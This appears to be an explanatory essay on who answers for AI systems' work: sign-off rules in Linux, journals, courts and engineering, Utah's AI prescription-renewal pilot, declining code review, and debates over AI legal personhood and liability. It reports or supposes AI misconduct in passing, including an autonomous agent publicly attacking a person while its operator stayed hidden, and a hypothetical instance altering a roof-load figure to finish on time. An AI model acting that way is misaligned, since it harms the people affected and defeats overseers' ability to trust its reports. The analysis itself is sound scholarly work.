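| Technological | Systems that nobody can explain or trace; machines without moral capacities; systems that outrun or outlast their oversight |
| Normative | Blame shifted onto others; claims that AI is inevitable or ungovernable; profit placed ahead of accountability |

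The categories can reinforce each other. For instance, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, and therefore harder to oversee. One theme came only from the interviews: people who build AI systems are often unaware of the professional standards that already apply to them. A new standard will not help much if they are unaware of it too. Another theme, "nominal responsibility", covers people who are formally responsible but have no authority to intervene, which is similar to Elish's crumple zone.

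Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case. They emphasize that it reversed the usual situation, in which people know who runs a machine but are tempted to blame the machine itself. The agent had a human-seeming identity and was the only visible actor, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week.

The count of 17 is less decisive than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources and studied a single, unusually autonomous system, and they acknowledge that the choice of case may partly explain the result. Some of their answers also describe the agent when it would be more useful to ask about its operator. For example, they correctly record that the agent is software and not a natural person, but a person installed it.

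Their discussion is more cautious than the title. They place the conditions on a scale, and most fall in the middle, where new rules or different incentives could make accountability possible. It is impossible at the far end, where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities, as AI systems do if they cannot experience punishment or remorse. For those cases they suggest making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting where people may deploy such systems. If every agent had to be registered under its operator's name, MJ Rathbun would have been no more capable of remorse, but Shambaugh would have known whom to contact on the first day.

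## Who signs when an AI did the work

Registering an agent's operator tells people whom to contact, but it doesn't require the operator to check anything the agent produces. Several fields already require a named person to take responsibility for a piece of work, and have had to decide what that person must do when an AI system did most of it. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most web servers and every Android phone, has one of the clearest rules.

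### The Linux kernel

Developers who submit a change to Linux include a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add this line. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility for the contribution. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy shipped with Linux 7.0 and that developers should also name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

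By signing off on a patch, a developer certifies that they have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, but does not promise that the code works. The terms are set out in the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the project adopted in 2004 after a company called SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. The AI policy also makes the submitter responsible for reviewing the code, which the certificate does not.

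Suppose a developer asks an agent to look for bugs in a network driver, and it finds one that slowly uses up memory. The patch would go through these steps:

1. The agent notes which version of the code it examined and tries to write a small test that triggers the bug. If the bug turns out not to be real, it stops.
2. It writes a fix, builds the kernel with it and runs the test again. If the fix fails, the agent drops it and tries another.
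3. It saves the fix with a description of the problem and the solution, but without a sign-off.
4. It looks up the maintainers responsible for the driver, lists anything it could not test, and hands the result to the developer. It must never send anything itself.
5. The developer reviews the code and adds two lines. One might read "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", which names the agent, the model and two code-checking tools. The other is the developer's own sign-off.
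6. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds another sign-off before passing it on.

Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer, used an earlier version of this scheme on the patch that proposed it. In *agents*, Levin (2025) credited Claude Opus 4 with a "Co-developed-by" line and signed off the patch himself. But the kernel's ordinary rules require every co-developer to sign off too, which an AI agent may not do. "Assisted-by" avoids this contradiction by recording that a tool took part without implying that it could certify anything.

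If a signed-off patch is faulty, maintainers remove it. The Linux kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so a user whose server crashes would struggle to sue the person who signed. The main penalty is a loss of trust. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches for a study, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject contributions from the whole university. Such a penalty deters people who want to keep contributing under their own names.

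Other projects are stricter. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD requires written approval for them from its core developers. Kroah-Hartman has submitted fixes for problems that an AI-assisted search found, with a note telling reviewers to verify everything independently. It's FOSS observes that the Linux policy's success will depend on how seriously people take the requirement for human review, but the policy does not specify how a maintainer could tell whether that review took place.

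### Scientific papers

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). These require an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of it. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, took the same position in 2023. It added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

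An AI system may already satisfy the first two requirements, since it can analyse data and write a draft, but it fails the requirement to agree to be accountable. COPE's point that AI systems are not legal entities is a weaker ground for excluding them, because a legislature could grant them legal status without making them better able to explain an error.

When a paper is wrong, the journal may correct or retract it, and the authors' employers may investigate them. In February 2024, a Frontiers journal retracted a paper within days of publishing it because its AI-generated figures had nonsensical labels and showed a rat with impossible anatomy. The authors had disclosed that they used the image generator Midjourney, but disclosure did not replace checking the figures. One peer reviewer had raised concerns about the figures and asked for revisions, but the authors did not make them and the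 journal published the paper anyway.

### Court filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. Only a lawyer, or a party without one, can sign.

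In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case about AI, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research but was not admitted to practise in the court concerned. His colleague Peter LoDuca therefore signed the filing, without reading the decisions it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. LoDuca was penalised for what he signed, although he had not used ChatGPT. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate.

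*Mata* is an early entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI system had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026) put it at 2,184 by 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Some of these parties had no lawyer. Charlotin also records a May 2026 decision that imposed a $1,000 penalty on a lawyer for a single invented case and required the lawyer to take further training and send the order to the client and the bar.

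Signers still need to check the output of specialist legal software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems designed to look up real sources hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The duty to make a reasonable inquiry already implied this check, but the new wording leaves a careless signer less room to argue.

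### Prescriptions and engineering drawings

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems the patient has, as Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* notes. The signature expresses the doctor's professional judgement that the drug and dose suit the patient. Software can prepare the prescription, but the law generally lets only licensed people approve it. A patient harmed by a doctor's carelessness can sue, and the licensing board can restrict or revoke the doctor's licence.

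Engineering has a stricter rule about how involved the signer must be. In the United States, licensed engineers may seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", meaning their direct control and personal supervision. Sealing plans that somebody else has finished is misconduct, known as plan stamping. An engineer who asked an AI agent for a complete bridge design, checked a few figures and sealed it could therefore break the rule even if the bridge was sound.

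In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without checking that connection. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. One of them, Jack Gillum, had sealed the building's structural drawings but left much of the work to others, and the courts held that his seal made him responsible for that work.

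| Field | What the signer certifies | May an AI sign? | If the work is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | The right to submit the code; under the AI policy, also takes responsibility for reviewing it | No | Maintainers remove the patch and may stop trusting the submitter |
| Medical research | A real contribution, approval of the final paper and accountability for it | No | Correction, retraction or an investigation |
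| US federal courts | A reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts | No | Fines, orders or professional discipline |
| Prescriptions | A judgement that the treatment suits the patient | Generally no | A malpractice claim or loss of licence |
| US engineering | Direct control and personal supervision of the work | No | A lawsuit or loss of licence |

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has authorised an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system covers about 190 common drugs, such as those for high blood pressure and diabetes. It cannot prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug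 Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the label with a national prescription record, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. The pilot began in January 2026 and was still in its first phase in May, so a licensed doctor had approved every renewal up to then.

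The rules for the later phases separate the name on the prescription from responsibility for it. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state will not discipline a clinician who is only "the named prescriber" on a renewal and has no contact with the patient. The company is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and it must protect the two state agencies involved from any claims. Patients keep all their legal remedies.

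Those remedies may be hard to use. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that its malpractice insurance covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. But its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not yet decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. A harmed patient can therefore identify the company but cannot be sure of winning a case against it.

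The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking for the pilot to stop. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the board, objecting in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that licensed clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

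The state's best argument, made in the Office's memorandum, is that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests with limited review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs from the record on file, without the prescriber's authorisation. An AI system that questions each patient may well be more thorough than a tired doctor with fifty requests to clear. But the Office also admits that up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

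The early results are encouraging but limited. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the other 9%. In *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, Yesil (2026) puts agreement at 97% after a second review, but cautions that agreement measures compliance with a protocol, not whether patients avoid harm over time.

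As a rough estimate from these figures, in the third phase the system would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and a first reviewer would question about 65 of them. Doctronic plans to sample 10% at random, so a doctor would see only six or seven of those 65. (Using the figure after a second review, a doctor would see about two of 22.) Sampling can show that a system is getting worse, but it does little for a patient whose renewal nobody looked at. Most of the disagreements may not have mattered much, since by the third month none had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

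### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister who would take charge of public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. In a video address to parliament, the avatar claimed that the constitution mentions duties and accountability but not flesh and blood. But the president did not appoint Diella the way he appointed the human ministers. His decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella.

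Rama therefore formally answers for Diella, and parliament can question him and vote him out. That satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability for the system as a whole. It is much less useful to a builder who wants to know why they lost a contract, because a prime minister is unlikely to have read the bids. An official who reviewed each award could give reasons for it, but would be doing much of the work that Diella was supposed to take over.

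### Whether a signature still means review

In most of these fields, a signature has value partly because someone is supposed to have looked at the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposal to change shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

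By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
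| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of human-reviewed pull requests that received a written comment also fell, from roughly 44% to 31%. Reviewers who approve code without commenting may have read it carefully, but they leave no evidence that they did.

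He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month at one company, and found that AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. This suggests that the main problem was the volume of code, rather than reviewers approving it without checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure would miss defects nobody had noticed yet, and people may notice fewer defects when they read less of the code. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may differ.

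Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests it examined in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found that human review declined as signs of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared once the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for most of it.

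Reviewers who check an AI's work may still trust it too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Any of them could have signed a report after examining the images, and the signature would not have shown how much the suggestion had influenced them.

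### Whether responsibility makes signers careful

On one view, a signature without real review is nominal, because the signer takes the blame for work they did not control. On this view, the signer is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Defenders of strict responsibility reply that people review properly when they know they will have to answer for the result. For example, LoDuca could have read the cases he cited, and presumably would have if he had expected a fine.

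Experiments give the reply some support. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. But in a 1998 study by some of the same researchers, making professional pilots accountable had no clear effect, though pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often. Professionals may differ from students because they arrive with a sense of responsibility, or lack of it, that an experimenter can't easily change.

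The court cases are harder to interpret. The number of decisions in Charlotin's database has roughly tripled in less than ten months, even though lawyers have known about *Mata* since 2023, so sanctions have not solved the problem. It is unclear whether the problem would be worse without them, because far more people now use AI to write filings and nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught because they feared a fine.

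Strict responsibility is most convincing where the signer has the time and skill to check. Looking up six court decisions takes an afternoon at most. Checking thousands of lines of code a week may be impossible, and a reviewer whose workload has doubled can meet a strict duty only by approving less. If the employer counts merged pull requests, that reviewer will feel pressure to approve them anyway, and punishing the reviewer won't reduce the workload or the pressure. Rule 11 partly deals with this by normally holding a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, so the penalty also reaches the people who decide how much work each lawyer gets. Employers in other fields could similarly share the signer's responsibility.

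A nominal signature still has some use, because it gives an injured person a name. LoDuca's signature exposed him to a fine, but he could not explain the decisions cited in his filing because he had never read them. Matplotlib's rule tests for this ability by requiring a human who can show that they understand the change. An employer could apply the rule to a random sample of approvals each month and ask the signers to explain what they had approved. This would take some time, but the employer would find empty sign-offs without waiting for a product to fail.

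## Whether the law could make the machine itself answerable

LoDuca's signature gave the court somebody to fine. A legislature could try to do without the human signer by letting people sue the AI system or letting the state prosecute it. This would be one way to build the kind of institution Fenoglio allows for, in which others could challenge a machine and impose sanctions on it. The legislature would first have to make the system a legal person, or at least give it some of a legal person's duties.

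### A status the law confers

The American scholar John Chipman Gray wrote in 1909 that anything with either legal rights or legal duties is a legal person. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes this as the dominant theory. On this theory, personhood is a status that lawmakers confer, regardless of the recipient's nature. Companies have this status, and courts let people sue them without first deciding whether List is right about companies' moral agency.

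Ships can also be defendants. In 1844 the US Supreme Court let the government confiscate the *Malek Adhel*, a brig whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treated the vessel as the offender. Nobody thought the brig was morally at fault, and its innocent owners bore the loss.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki offers a rival theory, in which legal personhood is a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers. Babies have only part of the bundle. They can own property and sue through a guardian, but they generally cannot be liable for harm. American law once held enslaved people liable for crimes while denying that they were persons. So a legislature could require an AI system to pay compensation without letting it vote. But some parts of the bundle are hard to separate. Liebman points out that a system that owed money would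 probably need the right to own property, and one facing criminal charges might need a right to due process.

No jurisdiction has recognised an AI system as a person, with one doubtful exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The government never published any documents to support this, and Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

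### The case for a machine that people can sue

In his classic 1992 paper, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. A trustee who mismanages the property may have to compensate that person, and an AI would have no money to do so. Solum replied that insurance could pay. A second objection was that a trustee needs judgement to handle events that nobody foresaw. This was a serious problem for the programs of 1992, which followed rules that people had written in advance. It is less serious for current models, although the experiments on rewording show that their judgement can depend on irrelevant details.

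In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was the last of several options, which also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personality in 2018. In October 2020, the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

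The idea has since returned in a different form. Salib and Goldstein, two of the three writers who proposed companies run by AIs, argue that advanced systems could usefully own property and make contracts themselves. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that a court could then punish a lawbreaking system by cutting off its access to computing power. But it also says that personhood is probably unwarranted for today's language models, and accepts that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change how an AI system behaves.

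Personhood could also spare victims the problem of many hands. If the system itself were liable, the victim could sue it and leave the firms that built and ran it to argue over who should refill its fund. This is an advantage only if the fund has enough money to pay the victim.

### A fund of 1 million and losses of 5 million

Suppose a developer creates an AI entity to run cold-storage warehouses and puts $1 million into its fund. The law makes only the entity liable for what it does. To save electricity, the entity lets its freezers run slightly too warm. One summer they fail, and fifty food suppliers each lose $100,000 of stock, for a total of $5 million.

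If the fund has no other debts and legal costs are ignored, each supplier gets $20,000. The suppliers, or their own insurers if they have any, bear the remaining $4 million in losses. The developer loses the $1 million it put in and owes nothing more.

| Who is liable | Fund pays | Entity's insurer pays | Developer pays | Suppliers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entity alone | $1m | – | – | $4m |
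| The entity, with $3m of insurance on top of its fund | $1m | $3m | – | $1m |
| The entity first, then the developer for any shortfall | $1m | – | $4m | – |
| The developer, with no AI entity | – | – | $5m | – |

The third and fourth rows cover cases where the developer can pay. The fund was the developer's money, so the developer is $5 million poorer in both cases, and making the machine a legal person changes only how the money is paid.

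A small fund is also a weak deterrent. Suppose that running the freezers warm saves $200,000 a year and creates a one in ten chance each year of the $5 million loss. The average harm is $500,000 a year, which is more than the saving. But the entity can never lose more than its $1 million fund, so its own average loss is only $100,000 a year. An entity that cared only about its fund would run the freezers warm and gain $100,000 a year on average, while its customers lost an average of $400,000. The fund would have to exceed $2 million to make the risk unprofitable and reach $5 million to compensate everyone.

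Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Compulsory insurance for the full $5 million would solve it if the insurer could check how warm the freezers were. The insurer would then add about $500,000 to the yearly premium of an entity that ran them warm, which is more than the entity would save on electricity. An insurer that could not check would charge careful and careless entities the same premium, so they would have no incentive to keep the freezers cold.

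Ordinary companies have the same problem, because their shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. But a company's victims can sometimes recover money from someone else. A lorry driver who carelessly injures someone is personally liable even if his employer is bankrupt, and courts sometimes make owners pay when they have abused a company's separate status. The warehouse entity may have no employees, and the law in this example protects its developer completely, so a defender of AI personhood cannot assume that the entity is no worse than a company with too little capital. Insurance does not require a new kind of legal person either, since most countries make drivers insure their cars without making the car a defendant.

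### Persons that shield their makers

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against the European proposal in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person, since legal personhood is a legal fiction, but they argue that lawmakers should not. People would use such systems to shield themselves from liability, they argue, and the systems could violate other people's rights with no effective way to hold the systems to account.

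States have already used a legal person in roughly this way. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to keep the price of tin stable, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 Britain's highest court held that the Council was a separate legal person and that the debts were its own. The states later paid part of the money in a settlement, though the court had not required it. The creditors were banks and metal traders who could have asked for guarantees before doing business with the Council. Someone defamed by an AI system, in an attack like MJ Rathbun's on Shambaugh, has no chance to ask for a guarantee beforehand.

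Salib and Goldstein's argument answers one part of this objection. If an AI had built up assets that it needed for its own goals, losing them might affect its conduct in a way that losing a developer's deposit would not. But the AI could perhaps avoid the loss. A ship under arrest stays in port, whereas someone could copy the warehouse system into a new entity with a fresh fund and leave the debts with the old one. Dishonest company directors do something similar, and courts can ban them from running companies. To enforce a ban on a copied system, officials would need to recognise the copy, which raises the same problem of identity as the three instances checking buildings.

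Personhood would work best as an addition to human liability. If the developer had to pay whatever the entity could not, personhood would no longer shield the developer, and victims could still claim from the entity's fund first. But the developer would then have little reason to want the arrangement, and lawmakers would have to ask what it added to suing the developer directly.

### Guilty intent

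Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a guilty act. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, someone acts purposely if causing a certain result is their "conscious object", and recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that ordinary criminal law could cover a case like that of instance B, which lowered the load figure for a school roof so that it could finish on time. He defined knowledge as taking in and processing facts, and intent as acting towards a goal. B would meet both definitions, because it had the correct figure and replaced it in order to finish. Hallevy also suggested that a malfunctioning system might have a defence resembling insanity.

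Whether he is right depends partly on what "conscious" means. It can mean only "deliberate", as when people say they made a conscious decision to take the bus. In that sense, B's change to the figure may qualify. If it means that the defendant had experiences, no prosecutor could prove the charge, because nobody knows how to establish this for an AI system. Courts have had little reason to choose between the two meanings, because human defendants who act deliberately almost always have experiences too.

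Guilt also requires more than intent. A seven-year-old can take a bicycle on purpose and hide it, but cannot be guilty of theft in most legal systems, partly because young children do not fully understand why such acts are wrong. The evidence that current models understand this is weak, so even a court that accepted Hallevy's account of intent might have to excuse B.

Companies can meet the requirement because the law attributes a person's state of mind to them. In 1909 the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to attribute a railway employee's intent to his employer. English law was stricter. In 1990 the judge in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case directed the jury to acquit the ferry company because the prosecution had not shown that anyone senior enough to count as the company's mind was guilty of manslaughter. Parliament responded in 2007 with an offence of corporate manslaughter that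 depends on how senior managers organised the company's activities, so prosecutors no longer need to prove that an individual director was guilty.

A legislature could likewise create an offence for AI systems that requires no guilty mind. People can already commit strict liability offences of this kind, such as selling adulterated food. But liability under the 2007 law still depends on what human managers did. An offence that B could commit with no human at fault would classify the event as a crime without showing whether B deserved blame.

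### A body to kick

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The philosopher Peter Asaro adapted the saying for robots in *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn* (2012). A robot has a body, so a court could lock it up or have it destroyed, but Asaro doubts that this would serve the purposes of punishment. Prison deters people because they value their freedom, and a robot might not care where it was. Punishing one robot could deter others only if they recognised that their own choices were similar and wanted to avoid the same punishment.

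An AI system that consists only of software does not even have a body. For AI systems, Hallevy proposed deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty and being switched off for a fixed period as the equivalent of prison. But a prisoner loses years of his life, while a system restored from disk can carry on from where it stopped, and its users are the ones who notice the gap. Deletion would at least stop that copy from doing more harm, but people also delete and retrain software that nobody blames.

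Some scholars think a conviction could matter even if the machine felt nothing. Ying Hu's *Robot Criminals* (2019), which Liebman cites among the defences of criminal liability for robots, argues that punishing a robot could express a community's condemnation of what it did and offer its victims some comfort. Surveys by Lima and colleagues suggest that many people would want this. But a public inquiry can also condemn what happened, and can then ask who chose the machine and who ignored the warnings. A trial of the machine might end before anyone asked those questions. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes that punishing an AI could be coherent in principle, but that smaller changes to existing law would deal with the problem with fewer drawbacks.

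### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, faced the question of whether a machine could be separately responsible. Jake Moffatt needed to fly in November 2022 after a grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt booked a flight and later learned from the airline's employees that the chatbot was wrong.

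Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for the information on it. Rivers was interpreting an argument that Air Canada had not explained, so the case is weaker evidence than it may seem that companies are trying to blame their software.

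The airline failed in its duty to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* reports damages of $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* gives the total as $812.02 and reports that the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But the airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal person. Employees are legal persons, and their employer is still normally liable for mistakes they make in the course of their work. If an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong advice by telephone, Air Canada could not have avoided liability by pointing out that the employee was a separate person. To protect the company, a law would have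 to make the machine a person and also release the company from the responsibility it would have for a human in the same job.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators have decided to rule out making AI systems themselves answerable. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or contain related provisions. Four states had enacted such laws by September 2026.

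| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting the state's code |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids courts, the legislature and certain other public bodies to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |

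AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans. Liebman does not count North Dakota's, because legislators removed the original prohibition before they passed the bill and left only a definition. Tennessee's law also appears to be only a definition, judging by the official summary on the tracking site FastDemocracy, which leaves Idaho and Utah as the only states that have banned AI personhood outright. Judges use a definition to interpret existing statutes, and a later statute could easily depart from it.

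The early laws denying AI legal personhood were mostly about other things. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was worried about rivers, farm animals and a planned robot brothel in Texas. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", and she had to rewrite it, apparently because humans are animals and companies might count as inanimate objects. Utah's law denies personhood to AI along with weather, plants and astronomical objects. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines legal personhood as including obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court could not make an AI system itself liable for damages even if that would help a victim.

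Newer bills address accountability more directly. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI". LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that a Kentucky legislator has asked for a similar bill for 2027, so that criminals cannot claim an AI system was responsible. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett sponsored a bill declaring that AI systems have no consciousness. He also chairs the committee that handles the state's AI bills. In November 2026, he told News 5 Cleveland that none of the eight bills before the committee was ready for a vote (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*).

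The fear behind these bills is reasonable, and Bryson and her colleagues share it. But the bills change little at present, because AI systems already lack legal personhood and companies cannot pass their liability to something the law does not recognise. California has banned the excuse itself, so defendants there cannot argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

Tony Rost objects in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that such laws close the question permanently, and he proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" overstates their effect, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, even one that claims to bind it. The laws do prevent judges from developing the idea case by case. Rost is right that a legislature cannot discover by voting whether AI systems are conscious, but it can decide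 who pays for the harm they do, and the bill need not mention consciousness.

The four laws also do not settle whether an AI system may run a company. Idaho's law expressly preserves the legal personality of companies, and AI Frontiers suggests that someone could set up an ordinary company and leave its decisions to AI agents. The developer of the cold-storage warehouses could use such a company instead of an AI entity. If the company had $1 million and caused $5 million in losses, the suppliers could again be left $4 million short, unless they could show that a human was also liable.

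## Who is liable for what an AI system does

The food suppliers who lost their stock would need a legal ground to claim the rest of their money from the people and companies behind the warehouse system. The usual grounds are negligence, product liability, responsibility for those who act on one's behalf, and contract. Courts and legislatures developed these before machines could plan their own actions, and an autonomous system can make each harder to prove.

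### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss of a reasonably foreseeable kind. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines how this would apply to AI agents. It reports the views of more than twenty lawyers and other specialists from government, universities and industry.

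Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the way it came about matters much less. A company can therefore be liable for harm its AI agent causes even though nobody can predict everything the agent will do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. He won because a burn was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose somebody money.

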